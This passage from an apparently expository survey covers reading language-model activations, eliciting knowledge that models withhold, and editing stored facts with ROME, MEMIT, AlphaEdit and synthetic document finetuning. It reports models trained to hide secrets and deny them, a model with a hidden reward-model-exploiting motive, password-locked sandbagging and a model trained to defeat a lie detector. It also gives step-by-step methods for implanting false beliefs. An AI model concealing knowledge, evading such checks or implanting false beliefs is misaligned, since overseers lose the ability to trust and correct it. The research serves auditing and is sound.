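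A high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence for any single claim in an explanation. Researchers can check claims about the input against the text. To test whether an explanation contains specific information, Lek and colleagues compare it with the explanation of a similar text in which that information is different. For example, a judge should be able to tell from the explanation of "Alice lent Bob a book" that Alice lent the book, and from the explanation of "Bob lent Alice a book" that Bob did. If the first explanation states only that someone lent a book, it describes the topic correctly but fails this test.

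Claims about a model's reasoning that are based on text explanations of its activations need evidence from another method. In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool for running code, rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate technique that traces which internal features contribute to an answer supported this conclusion.

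It may also be possible to train the verbaliser to invent less. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded true claims and penalised false ones in a short final phase of training. This improved accuracy substantially, but doing it throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges.

### Blind spots

An oracle can also fail to report information that it has received. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of an 8-billion-weight Qwen model to hint at one of five secret words without saying it. They then trained oracles on the activations of these models. One might expect an oracle to read the model it was trained on best, but the opposite happened:

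| Model used to train the oracle | Exact word named (%) | Word or close associate named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no secret | 94 | 99 |
| Model with a different secret word | 71 | 86 |
| Model with the same secret word | 35 | 51 |

For example, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model was poor at finding "leaf" but could still find other words. The differences were smaller for models that refused to give hints, because all the oracles did worse on those.

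A probe on the oracle's activations could still identify the secret word well above chance, so the information reached the oracle but was missing from its answer. Removing the effect of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 partly restored the answer. One plausible explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore a concept present in every training example, because that concept never helps it choose between answers.

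If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the target model doesn't represent it. A researcher can query a second oracle, trained on the original model or a different one, and train a probe for the concept. If either detects it, the first oracle missed it. Unrelated prompts provide a control for positive findings. If the oracle reports a secret the target model was trained on even during an unrelated conversation, it may have detected a lasting trace of that training rather than something the model is using at that moment.

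Bazzani and Mossing found a similar problem with layers in the secret-word models they studied. For six of the words, their autoencoder worked better on activations from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. Giving it activations from many layers at once helped.

### Whether the description comes from the activation

Even an accurate description may not come from what the target model has computed. Suppose the target processes a text about the United States and an oracle correctly outputs that the country's currency is the dollar. The target may have retrieved this fact, but the oracle could also have recovered the words "United States" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own weights.

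Li and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes and with LIT, a forerunner of Activation Oracles that also trains a reader to answer questions about activations. They asked about six kinds of fact, including currencies and the sports that athletes play. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, LIT answered 64% of the questions correctly and Patchscopes 38%. The Llama model also scored 64% when it received only the original text and the question. They trained another model to rebuild the text from the activations, and answers based on the rebuilt text were about as accurate as LIT's for most kinds of fact. So correct answers to these questions can't show that a reader has found anything beyond the input text.

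To separate the target model's knowledge from the reader's, Li and colleagues taught the target invented facts about fictional people. Readers that had never encountered these people got every answer wrong. When the reader knew the facts but the target didn't, LIT still gave answers matching those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but none could have come from the target's knowledge. The failures on the first test are harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the facts in an accessible form. In a related experiment, a linear probe found the facts only 18% to 38% of the time.

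Karvonen and colleagues repeated the first test with their oracles. They taught target models facts such as a fictional person's favourite food, then gave the models a prompt containing only the person's name. The oracles had learned from activations of the original models, so neither the prompt nor the oracles' own weights contained the facts. For open models, the oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. These scores are modest, but they are good evidence that oracles can read some information that is only in the target's activations.

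The auditing game lacks this control. Its verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it had already learned from the documents about reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the result as bringing out the model's knowledge. That may be enough for an auditor, who only wants to discover the motive. But showing that the activations carried the information would require a verbaliser copied from the ordinary Haiku 3.5.

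When researchers haven't planted the knowledge being read out, the best available control is to give a model the text without the activations. Bazzani and Mossing asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better with explanations of a few of its activations than with the text. The verbaliser had received extra training, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the explanations did supply information that the model couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen did with either. The clues were therefore in the text, so a text-only control with a weak model can exaggerate how much a reading reveals beyond what the text contains.

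Explanations seem less useful for finding out what caused a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change what the model did. Changing the prompt and running the model again is more reliable.

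## Getting a model to state what it withholds

Elicitation means changing the prompt, sampling or weights so that a model itself outputs the knowledge it has stored. It matters most when a model's training discourages certain answers. Such a model may give the same false answer as one that never stored the fact, or one that stored it but can't recall it.

### Silence and ignorance

Qwen3 models often make false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. But *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) shows that the same models occasionally answer such questions correctly. If a correct answer is too detailed to be a guess, the model must have the information.

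A model that states a fact only some of the time isn't necessarily withholding it, because models also recall obscure facts only some of the time. Reasoning helped models recall many facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, but it made almost no difference on the censored subjects. The larger Qwen model scored 42.8 out of 100 for truthfulness without reasoning and 42.1 with it. Changes to the prompt that supplied no facts about these subjects helped much more, so poor recall probably doesn't explain most of the false answers.

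Withholding is also more plausible if the answer changes when the reason to withhold it changes. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 multiple-choice questions in a neutral version and in a version implying that the user wanted to harm someone. They counted the model as knowing an answer if it was right in at least 75% of 20 neutral attempts. If it knew the answer but its accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points in the other version, they counted it as dishonest. This separates honesty from accuracy, which the data company Scale AI says many supposed tests of honesty fail to do.

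Giving a model a different task can also bring out information that it doesn't use in its ordinary answers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese-developed models refused 42% of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise people. When asked to classify such requests, three of the models correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilising 95.2% of the time. The refusals therefore don't seem to come from mistaking criticism for a call to action.

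### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can be surer of what a model is hiding if they plant the secret themselves. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The training conversations never contained the word, so each model had to infer it from the hints. But another model could use the hints to guess the word within ten attempts for 95% of the versions. The logit lens, with one guess per attempt, did so for only 35%.

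*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, added secrets that are harder to guess from ordinary conversation. One set of models learned the user's gender from 500 questions and answers. In one example, the user asked about daily iron intake without mentioning her gender, and the answer gave the amount recommended for women. A 70-billion-weight Llama model learned to follow coded instructions in the user's message, such as one to write its answer as a telegram. All the models also learned to refuse or deny when asked about their secret.

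To check that the models had learned the user's gender, the researchers asked them 400 questions whose right answer depended on it. The models scored about as well as the original model did when its prompt stated the gender.

A smaller model then acted as an auditor and guessed the secret from a conversation. The researchers told it what type of secret to look for. In some tests, the auditor also received information from inside the secret-keeping model, such as the output of the logit lens or the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components. In others, it received an extra answer, obtained by changing the form of the conversation.

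The table gives the best result in each category. Results for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and the result for the coded instruction is a similarity score out of 100 for the best of five guesses.

| Secret | Ordinary requests, conversation only | Ordinary requests, with internals | Direct questions, conversation only | Direct questions, with internals | Direct questions, changed conversation |
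|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 42.1 | 85.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Coded instruction | 23.7 | 48.8 | 13.4 | 52.2 | 96.8 |
| User's gender | 51.8 | 85.4 | 50.5 | 87.0 | 97.7 |

Access to the model's internals helped with all three secrets on ordinary requests. On direct questions, methods without that access did better, although no method worked well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, so the activations may not contain it. To give hints, however, the model has to retrieve the word. They also found that training had strongly suppressed the English word, and that success improved when the model could give the word in another language.

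The score of 96.8 for the coded instruction is harder to interpret because the original Llama model could already decode some of these instructions. Some of the score may therefore reflect an ability to decode text rather than knowledge that the model was hiding.

### Models trained to avoid political subjects

Researchers can use the Qwen3 models as a test bed without training them first. Casademunt and colleagues had a GPT model write 960 questions about 12 politically sensitive subjects. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. They used ten to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them.

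The reference facts come from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored OpenAI model, which answered each question 20 times. The answers were split into single facts, and more than 1,500 of these occurred at least three times and passed a check by a Google model. The facts for a question about symbols used to remember the Tiananmen protests include candles and the image of "Tank Man".

The model under test then answers each question ten times. A grader model marks whether each answer states, omits or contradicts a reference fact, and scores the answer's overall truthfulness. A fact counts as stated if more of the ten answers state it than contradict it. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

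| Method | 32B: facts stated (%) | 32B: facts contradicted (%) | 8B: facts stated (%) | 8B: facts contradicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Worked examples in the context | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Training on honesty in unrelated matters | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| Steering | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Uncensored reference model | 97.8 | 0.8 | 97.8 | 0.8 |

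Steering, which adds a vector to the activations, did about as well as worked examples on the larger model, but honesty training was clearly best on the smaller one. Worked examples also helped three much larger open models. The examples raised DeepSeek-R1's average truthfulness score from 15.3 to 76.9 and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27.1 to 50.5.

None of the data used for these methods concerned the sensitive subjects, so the additional facts must have come from the models themselves. But examples of random conversations also raised truthfulness, as did training on ordinary chat data, so the methods may not work by making a model more honest. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that filling the context with earlier exchanges may weaken the effect of the censorship training.

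No method removed all the falsehoods. With the most successful method in the table, Qwen3-32B still contradicted ten times as many facts as the reference model did. Some of these contradictions may be ordinary errors unrelated to censorship.

### A model as judge of its own answers

A censored model can often recognise that its own answer is false. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on truthful and on untruthful answers, was 86.3% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 91.8% for the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. For the smaller Qwen model it was 83.2%, compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1 mini.

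The smaller model did worse mainly because it raised more false alarms. It recognised 95.5% of the untruthful answers but also flagged 29% of the truthful ones, whereas GPT-4.1 mini flagged 6.5%. The researchers excluded answers on which their measures of truthfulness disagreed, so these figures cover the clearer cases.

Asking the models directly whether their last answer contained errors worked less well. Balanced accuracy fell to 75.3% for the larger model and to 34.4%, worse than guessing, for the smaller one. A plausible explanation is that censorship training mainly affects what a model says about a subject in its own answers, and has less effect on how it judges someone else's text.

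These results suggest that the models have information that contradicts their answers. But a judge could also recognise an untruthful answer by its official tone, without knowing the facts. Asking the judge to correct the false statement would be a stricter test. Linear probes trained on statements about other subjects also separated truthful answers from untruthful ones, with a balanced accuracy of 71.3% on the larger model and 82.7% on the smaller.

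Wang and colleagues also found self-judgement hard to beat in a different set of models, where it reached an average AUROC of 0.82. Honesty training raised this to 0.88. Probes did worse than asking the models directly.

### Honesty training

Wang and colleagues also tested honesty training, in which a model is trained on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception. Two of their five test beds use Claude Sonnet 3.7 as released, and the other three use Claude models further trained to conceal something. Honesty training raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%.

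The researchers did not allow training on labelled examples from the test beds, because a model could learn the right answers from those examples, and nobody could then tell whether the answers were already stored in it.

Further training on any data might make a model forget its training to conceal, so Wang and colleagues also trained the same models on code, general instructions and web text. Honesty training clearly did better than all of these. It helped much less with the model from the auditing game described earlier, which exploits biases in reward models. That model answered honestly about its goal 36% of the time after honesty training and 10% with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well the model understands its own goal, so the highest possible score may be well below 100%.

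### What a good elicitation result requires

A researcher needs to know the right answer from a source other than the model under test. Researchers know the secrets they plant, but the reference facts about Chinese politics come from another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, and were checked by a Google model. The two models could share the same errors, so experts could check a sample. GPT-4.1 mini's score of 97.8% is also high partly because the facts came from its own answers.

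The score should count false claims as well as true ones. Worked examples raised the share of facts in a single answer from the smaller Qwen model from 14.1% to 33.7%, but the share of answers containing a false claim went from 45.4% to 48.4%. Another method reduced that share to 14.9%, but the model then often stopped after a few words and stated only 8.6% of the facts.

An elicitation method can also induce the answer it is meant to detect. If a method makes any model say its user is a woman, it will appear to work perfectly on a model trained to assume this. Cywiński and colleagues avoided this by averaging scores over models trained to assume a woman and models trained to assume a man, so such a method would score 50%. They also gave the auditor information from inside the original models, which had no secrets. This didn't help it guess the gender and made its guesses about the secret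 word worse.

Control questions test for false confessions. Cooney asked his models 78 questions about the user's gender and 80 control questions about matters such as age and hair colour, on which they had no hidden information. If a method also makes a model claim to know the user's hair colour, the model's confession about gender is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that solves mathematics problems properly only when the prompt contains a password. When the model continued the conversation as the user, it rejected 77% of its wrong solutions but also 40% of its correct ones.

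### Trained secrets and other withholding

A planted secret can be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret and made methods that use the models' internals look unrealistically good on the word models. In the revised version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat data, and methods without internal access now perform best on direct questions for every secret.

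The earlier doubt about whether trained models hold the beliefs they deny also applies here. Cooney found limited evidence of such beliefs in most of the seven families of open models he examined. In tasks unlike the training data, earlier models trained to hide a user's gender assumed that gender much less reliably than his own models did. For example, one of his models uses feminine endings when it translates a user's sentence into French and mentions the user's gender in its reasoning, but denies knowing it when asked. An earlier model might only have learned to answer certain questions in a certain way, in which case eliciting the gender would bring out a trained response, but not necessarily something the model treats as true.

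The censored Qwen models are more realistic, but their developers still trained them to avoid these subjects. The methods that worked on them may fail on a model that is better at concealing information. Claude Sonnet 3.7's wrong answers to users who seemed to intend harm are closer to a case where nobody trained the model to withhold information. However, Wang and colleagues kept the model from refusing and selected questions that it answered wrongly under these conditions, so they can't say how often this happens in ordinary use.

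### When elicitation fails

Failing to get a model to state something is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. With direct questions to the secret-word models, the auditor named the word at most 7.2% of the time, even though the models' hints depended on it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number placed in the prompt, but leaked information about the number in their other output.

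Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, uses activations to look for an answer that a model won't give. The method resembles a forensic test that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives. It starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly under normal conditions, and calculates

w = average of (activation at the correct option − mean activation at the wrong options)

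Each option in a new question gets the score x·w, where x is the option's activation. The option with the highest score is the one the model seems to recognise.

In eight models instructed to answer falsely, the method found the correct option for 70% to 87% of the questions they could answer. For questions they couldn't answer, it found the correct option for only 28% to 40%, close to the 25% expected by chance. It also found 93% of the answers withheld by a password-locked model that another group built. The method is less reliable at telling whether a model is withholding the answer to a particular question or doesn't know it. Its AUROC on this task was 0.72 for a model that Dingeto trained to give wrong answers.

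Dingeto also applied the method to models after unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. In one Gemma model, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions it could never answer. This is some evidence that the knowledge is no longer available, but other researchers have used light further training to restore some knowledge after unlearning. The method also can't distinguish removed knowledge from knowledge that a model never had. Dingeto then trained a model to defeat the method. Recognition fell to the level for unknown questions, although the model could still answer 71% of the questions correctly when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

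## Changing a stored fact

Knowledge editing means changing a particular stored fact while leaving the rest of the model as it was. Facts go out of date and models learn some of them wrongly, but retraining a large model to correct one fact would be far too expensive. Researchers usually test their methods by inserting false facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, because a model is unlikely to assign Paris a higher probability than Seattle unless the edit has worked.

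The obvious method is to train the model a little further on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in Paris". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried this with 2,000 false facts on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, adjusting only one feed-forward layer. The model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one every time. But it also did so for almost 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects, which for the Space Needle would include other Seattle landmarks. A useful method has to change the target fact without also changing the answers to these prompts.

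### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues therefore looked for the part of the model that recalls the fact, so that they could change only that part. Their technique, causal tracing, runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" under three conditions:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researcher saves all the activations.
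2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt mentions, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

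The effect of the activation is

indirect effect = P("Seattle") in the restored run − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

The researcher repeats the restored run for every token and layer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399, or about 43% of the probability that the noise had removed.

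Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the largest version of GPT-2. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject, in layer 15 of 48, raised the average probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

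Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the feed-forward and attention parts separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing. At the last subject token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. When they restored an early activation but held the later feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, the early activation lost its effect. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add its attributes, which fits the account of these layers as key-value memories.

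The decisive token is sometimes an earlier one in the subject. When the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the effect was at "Windows". The general pattern still seems to hold in newer models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the same site in an 8-billion-weight LLaMA 3 model and a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model. They also found it, more weakly, in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In the Qwen model, early attention layers also contributed, but less than the feed-forward layers, a milder result than Choe and colleagues reported for Qwen-based models.

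### ROME

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test whether the traced layers store facts. ROME changes one weight matrix in one feed-forward layer.

A feed-forward layer has two such matrices. The first, together with the function f, turns the incoming vector into a long list of numbers, and the second, W, turns that list into the layer's output. ROME treats the whole list as a single key k and the output as its value v, so v = Wk. The account given earlier instead treated each row of the first matrix as a separate key. ROME edits a fact in three steps.

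To choose the key, k, the researcher runs the model on short, varied texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the lists of numbers at the last token. Using the name alone made the edits somewhat less successful.

**Choosing the value.** The researcher searches for an output v that would make the model continue "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris" if the layer produced v at the subject's last token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. The model's weights do not change at this stage.

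**Inserting the pair.** W must now map k to v while disturbing other pairs as little as possible. Let the columns of a matrix K be the old keys and the columns of V their values, and assume that training has fitted W to them with the smallest possible squared error, ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives

W C = V Kᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ

The new matrix W′ should minimise the same error, but under the condition that W′k = v. Minimising under a condition adds a term with an unknown vector L, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

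W′ C = V Kᵀ + L kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W) C = L kᵀ. Since C is symmetric, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives

W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

To find L, apply this matrix to k and require the result to be v. Then Wk + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = v, and so

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the current one, and the denominator is a single number. ROME adds a matrix that is a column multiplied by a row, so the matrix has rank one, which is where the method gets its name. C, the covariance of the keys, describes which directions the old keys use and how strongly. No full list of the old keys exists, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys that the model computed on Wikipedia text. The sample size doesn't affect the scale of the edit, because any constant factor in C cancels out.

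A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). The present output is Wk = (1, 0), so

L = ((0, 1) − (1, 0)) / 1 = (−1, 1)

ROME adds a matrix with the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so W′ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). W′ maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended.

The edit also affects the outputs for other keys. The output for any key x changes by L multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀx, and in this example (C⁻¹k)ᵀx is the first number in x. The output for the nearby key (0.8, 0.6) therefore changes by 0.8L, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), while the output for (0, 1), which is at right angles to k, stays the same. If (0.8, 0.6) belonged to another landmark in Seattle, the edit would move that landmark most of the way to Paris.

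Real keys overlap in this way because they represent more than the identity of one subject. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, point out that a key contains components that respond similarly to many subjects, for example because those subjects are all proper nouns. An edit that uses these components will affect many subjects.

C limits the damage in directions that many keys use. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the old keys use the first component more strongly, and the edit concerns k = (0.8, 0.6). Then C⁻¹k = (0.2, 0.6) and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 0.52. The key (1, 0) receives 0.2 / 0.52, or about 0.38 of the change, instead of the 0.8 it would receive if C were the identity. But the key (0, 1) now receives 1.15 of the change instead of 0.6. The formula shifts the disturbance towards directions that the sampled keys rarely use, where it should do less harm on average,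 but it may still damage a particular fact whose key lies in one of those directions.

After an edit, a model can write surprisingly coherent text. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it wrote that the island was near Loch Lomond, which the edit hadn't mentioned. But when they changed the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2 to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The search for v is meant to prevent such unintended changes but doesn't always succeed.

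ROME also works in only one direction, a limit that resembles the reversal curse. The key comes from the subject, so the edit applies when a prompt mentions the Space Needle. A question about which famous tower stands in Paris produces a different key, so changing that answer takes a second edit.

### MEMIT

Developers usually need to change more than one fact. ROME works poorly for making many changes one after another, because each edit can disturb the facts edited before it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which makes thousands of edits together and spreads them over several layers.

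Within each layer, MEMIT relaxes ROME's requirement that the new key must produce exactly the new value. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, it minimises the squared error on old and new pairs together. If the columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and each column of R is the wanted output for one fact minus the present output, then the change to W is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

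C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of keys. A typical λ is 15,000, which gives the old associations as much weight as 15,000 average keys. A larger λ protects the old associations better but makes new facts harder to insert.

The two-dimensional example shows the compromise. If C₀ is the identity, the old memory amounts to two pairs, which map (1, 0) and (0, 1) to themselves. The new pair, which maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), contradicts the first. ROME overrides the old pair completely. MEMIT's formula makes half of the change, so the output for (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5). Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the old keys rarely match a new one so exactly, so most edits lose much less of the intended change.

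Because every layer adds to the residual stream, several layers can each supply part of the new information, and no single matrix has to change very much. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and proceeded as follows:

1. For each fact, search for the vector that would make the model answer "Paris" if it were added to the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 8.
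2. Change W in layer 3 so that this layer supplies about one sixth of that vector.
3. Run the model again, since the change in layer 3 affects what the later layers receive, and measure how much of the vector is still missing.
4. Change layer 4 to supply one fifth of the missing part, layer 5 one quarter, and so on. Layer 8 supplies whatever remains.

For every layer, the rule is

contribution = missing part / number of layers still to edit

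If each layer supplied exactly its share, all six would contribute equally. In practice, changes to earlier layers have side effects on later ones, so the procedure measures the missing part again each time.

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert up to 10,000 facts at once. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that this takes about nine hours on GPT-J, or roughly three seconds per fact. But MEMIT also does harm when it is used repeatedly to insert single facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that a series of single edits to GPT-J steadily worsened its answers about neighbouring subjects.

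### AlphaEdit

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones, so it allows some damage to old facts when that helps a new fact enough. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this damage in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of preserved keys.

The first step is to collect 100,000 keys for facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. The second is to find the directions that none of these keys use, which together form what mathematicians call a null space. The third is to construct a matrix P that projects any vector onto those directions. Since a preserved key has no component in them, P K₀ = 0. If the researcher multiplies a change Δ by P before adding it to the weights, then

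(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

and every preserved key still produces its old output, however large Δ is. Fang and colleagues look for the change that inserts the new facts under this restriction. Their solution is

ΔP = R K₁ᵀ P (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where Kₚ contains the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds and I is the identity matrix. The term with Kₚ discourages a new round of edits from undoing earlier ones, and I keeps the change small.

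Suppose the nearby key (0.8, 0.6) is on the list of preserved keys. The only direction perpendicular to it is (0.6, −0.8), and projecting k = (1, 0) onto that direction gives (0.36, −0.48). Leaving out the term that keeps the change small, a key (a, b) then receives a − 1.33b of the change. The edited key (1, 0) receives all of it, and the preserved key receives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. But (0, 1), which ROME didn't disturb at all, receives −1.33 times the change. Such effects are hard to avoid with only two dimensions, so the example exaggerates them. But it shows that protecting some keys can increase the disturbance to others, and that the guarantee covers only keys in the sample.

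Even for those keys, the protection is approximate. The 100,000 preserved keys far outnumber a layer's dimensions, so there may be no direction orthogonal to all of them. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as unused if the corresponding eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ, a measure of how strongly the sample uses it, is below 0.01.

AlphaEdit still alters neighbouring facts, though less than MEMIT does. After 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-weight LLaMA 3 model, the score for leaving them unchanged had fallen from 89 to 68 with AlphaEdit and to 52 with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained a similar AlphaEdit score of 69. They found that the method remained stable up to 3,000 edits, as Fang and colleagues had reported, but deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made the models less likely to refuse unsafe requests. One plausible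 reason is that AlphaEdit computes P once, from a fixed sample, while the model's weights keep changing.

Suresh and Hariharan also had uneven results on newer model families. The method relies on assumptions about how a model arranges its matrices and splits names into tokens, and if it takes the key from the wrong place, the guarantee protects the wrong thing. Another improvement is to remove from the key k the components that subjects share before calculating the edit. Park and colleagues estimated these components from the keys of 10,000 entities. In their tests, removing them preserved unedited facts much better than AlphaEdit alone.

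### Whether tracing shows where to edit

The original argument for these methods was that causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, and that the fact should be edited there. Meng and colleagues supported this by showing that the layers with the strongest average tracing effects were also layers where ROME worked well on average. Hase and colleagues checked whether the same relationship holds for individual facts.

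They took 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. For many of these, tracing pointed to layers well outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact at various layers and measured success as

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raised "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95, its score would be 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95.

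Contrary to the rationale, facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at that layer, at −0.13, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

That last comparison is not very decisive, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last one, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. There, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. One would expect location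 to matter most for erasing a fact, so the negative result there is hard to dismiss.

Hase and colleagues propose this explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information about a subject builds up in the residual stream over many layers, and a strong enough addition at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They find this somewhat puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

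Tracing still helps explain how a model recalls facts. It correctly identified the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But it doesn't show which layer to edit for a given fact. In practice, researchers can find that layer by trying several and measuring the results, as Park and Jo did. In their diffusion models, the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those that tracing identified.

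The finding also weakens the reverse inference, from where an edit succeeds to where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as confirmation that facts are stored there. But if an edit can succeed in a layer that contributes little to recalling a fact, its success is poor evidence of where the fact was stored. ROME may work more by adding a stronger signal on top of the old record than by replacing it. In that case, some of the original information could survive elsewhere in the weights. This would matter little when correcting an address but a great deal when removing dangerous knowledge. The experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models could behave differently.

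### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning avoids the question of location altogether. It implants a claim by training a model on many generated documents that take the claim for granted, much as the model learned its other facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use it with claims such as that cakes are usually baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Their procedure, with the Space Needle as an illustration, has five steps:

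1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It should include background, supporting reasons and likely consequences. For a Space Needle in Paris, the description would have to settle who built it there, why, and what stands on its site in Seattle.
2. Have a language model list kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then propose specific documents of each kind. One might be a travel guide to Paris, and another an engineering paper on how the tower withstands wind.
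3. Have the model write the documents in full, then criticise and revise them.
4. Put the same short tag at the start of every generated document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web texts without the tag.
5. Train the model on the mixture to predict the next token, as in its original training, but don't train it to predict the tag.

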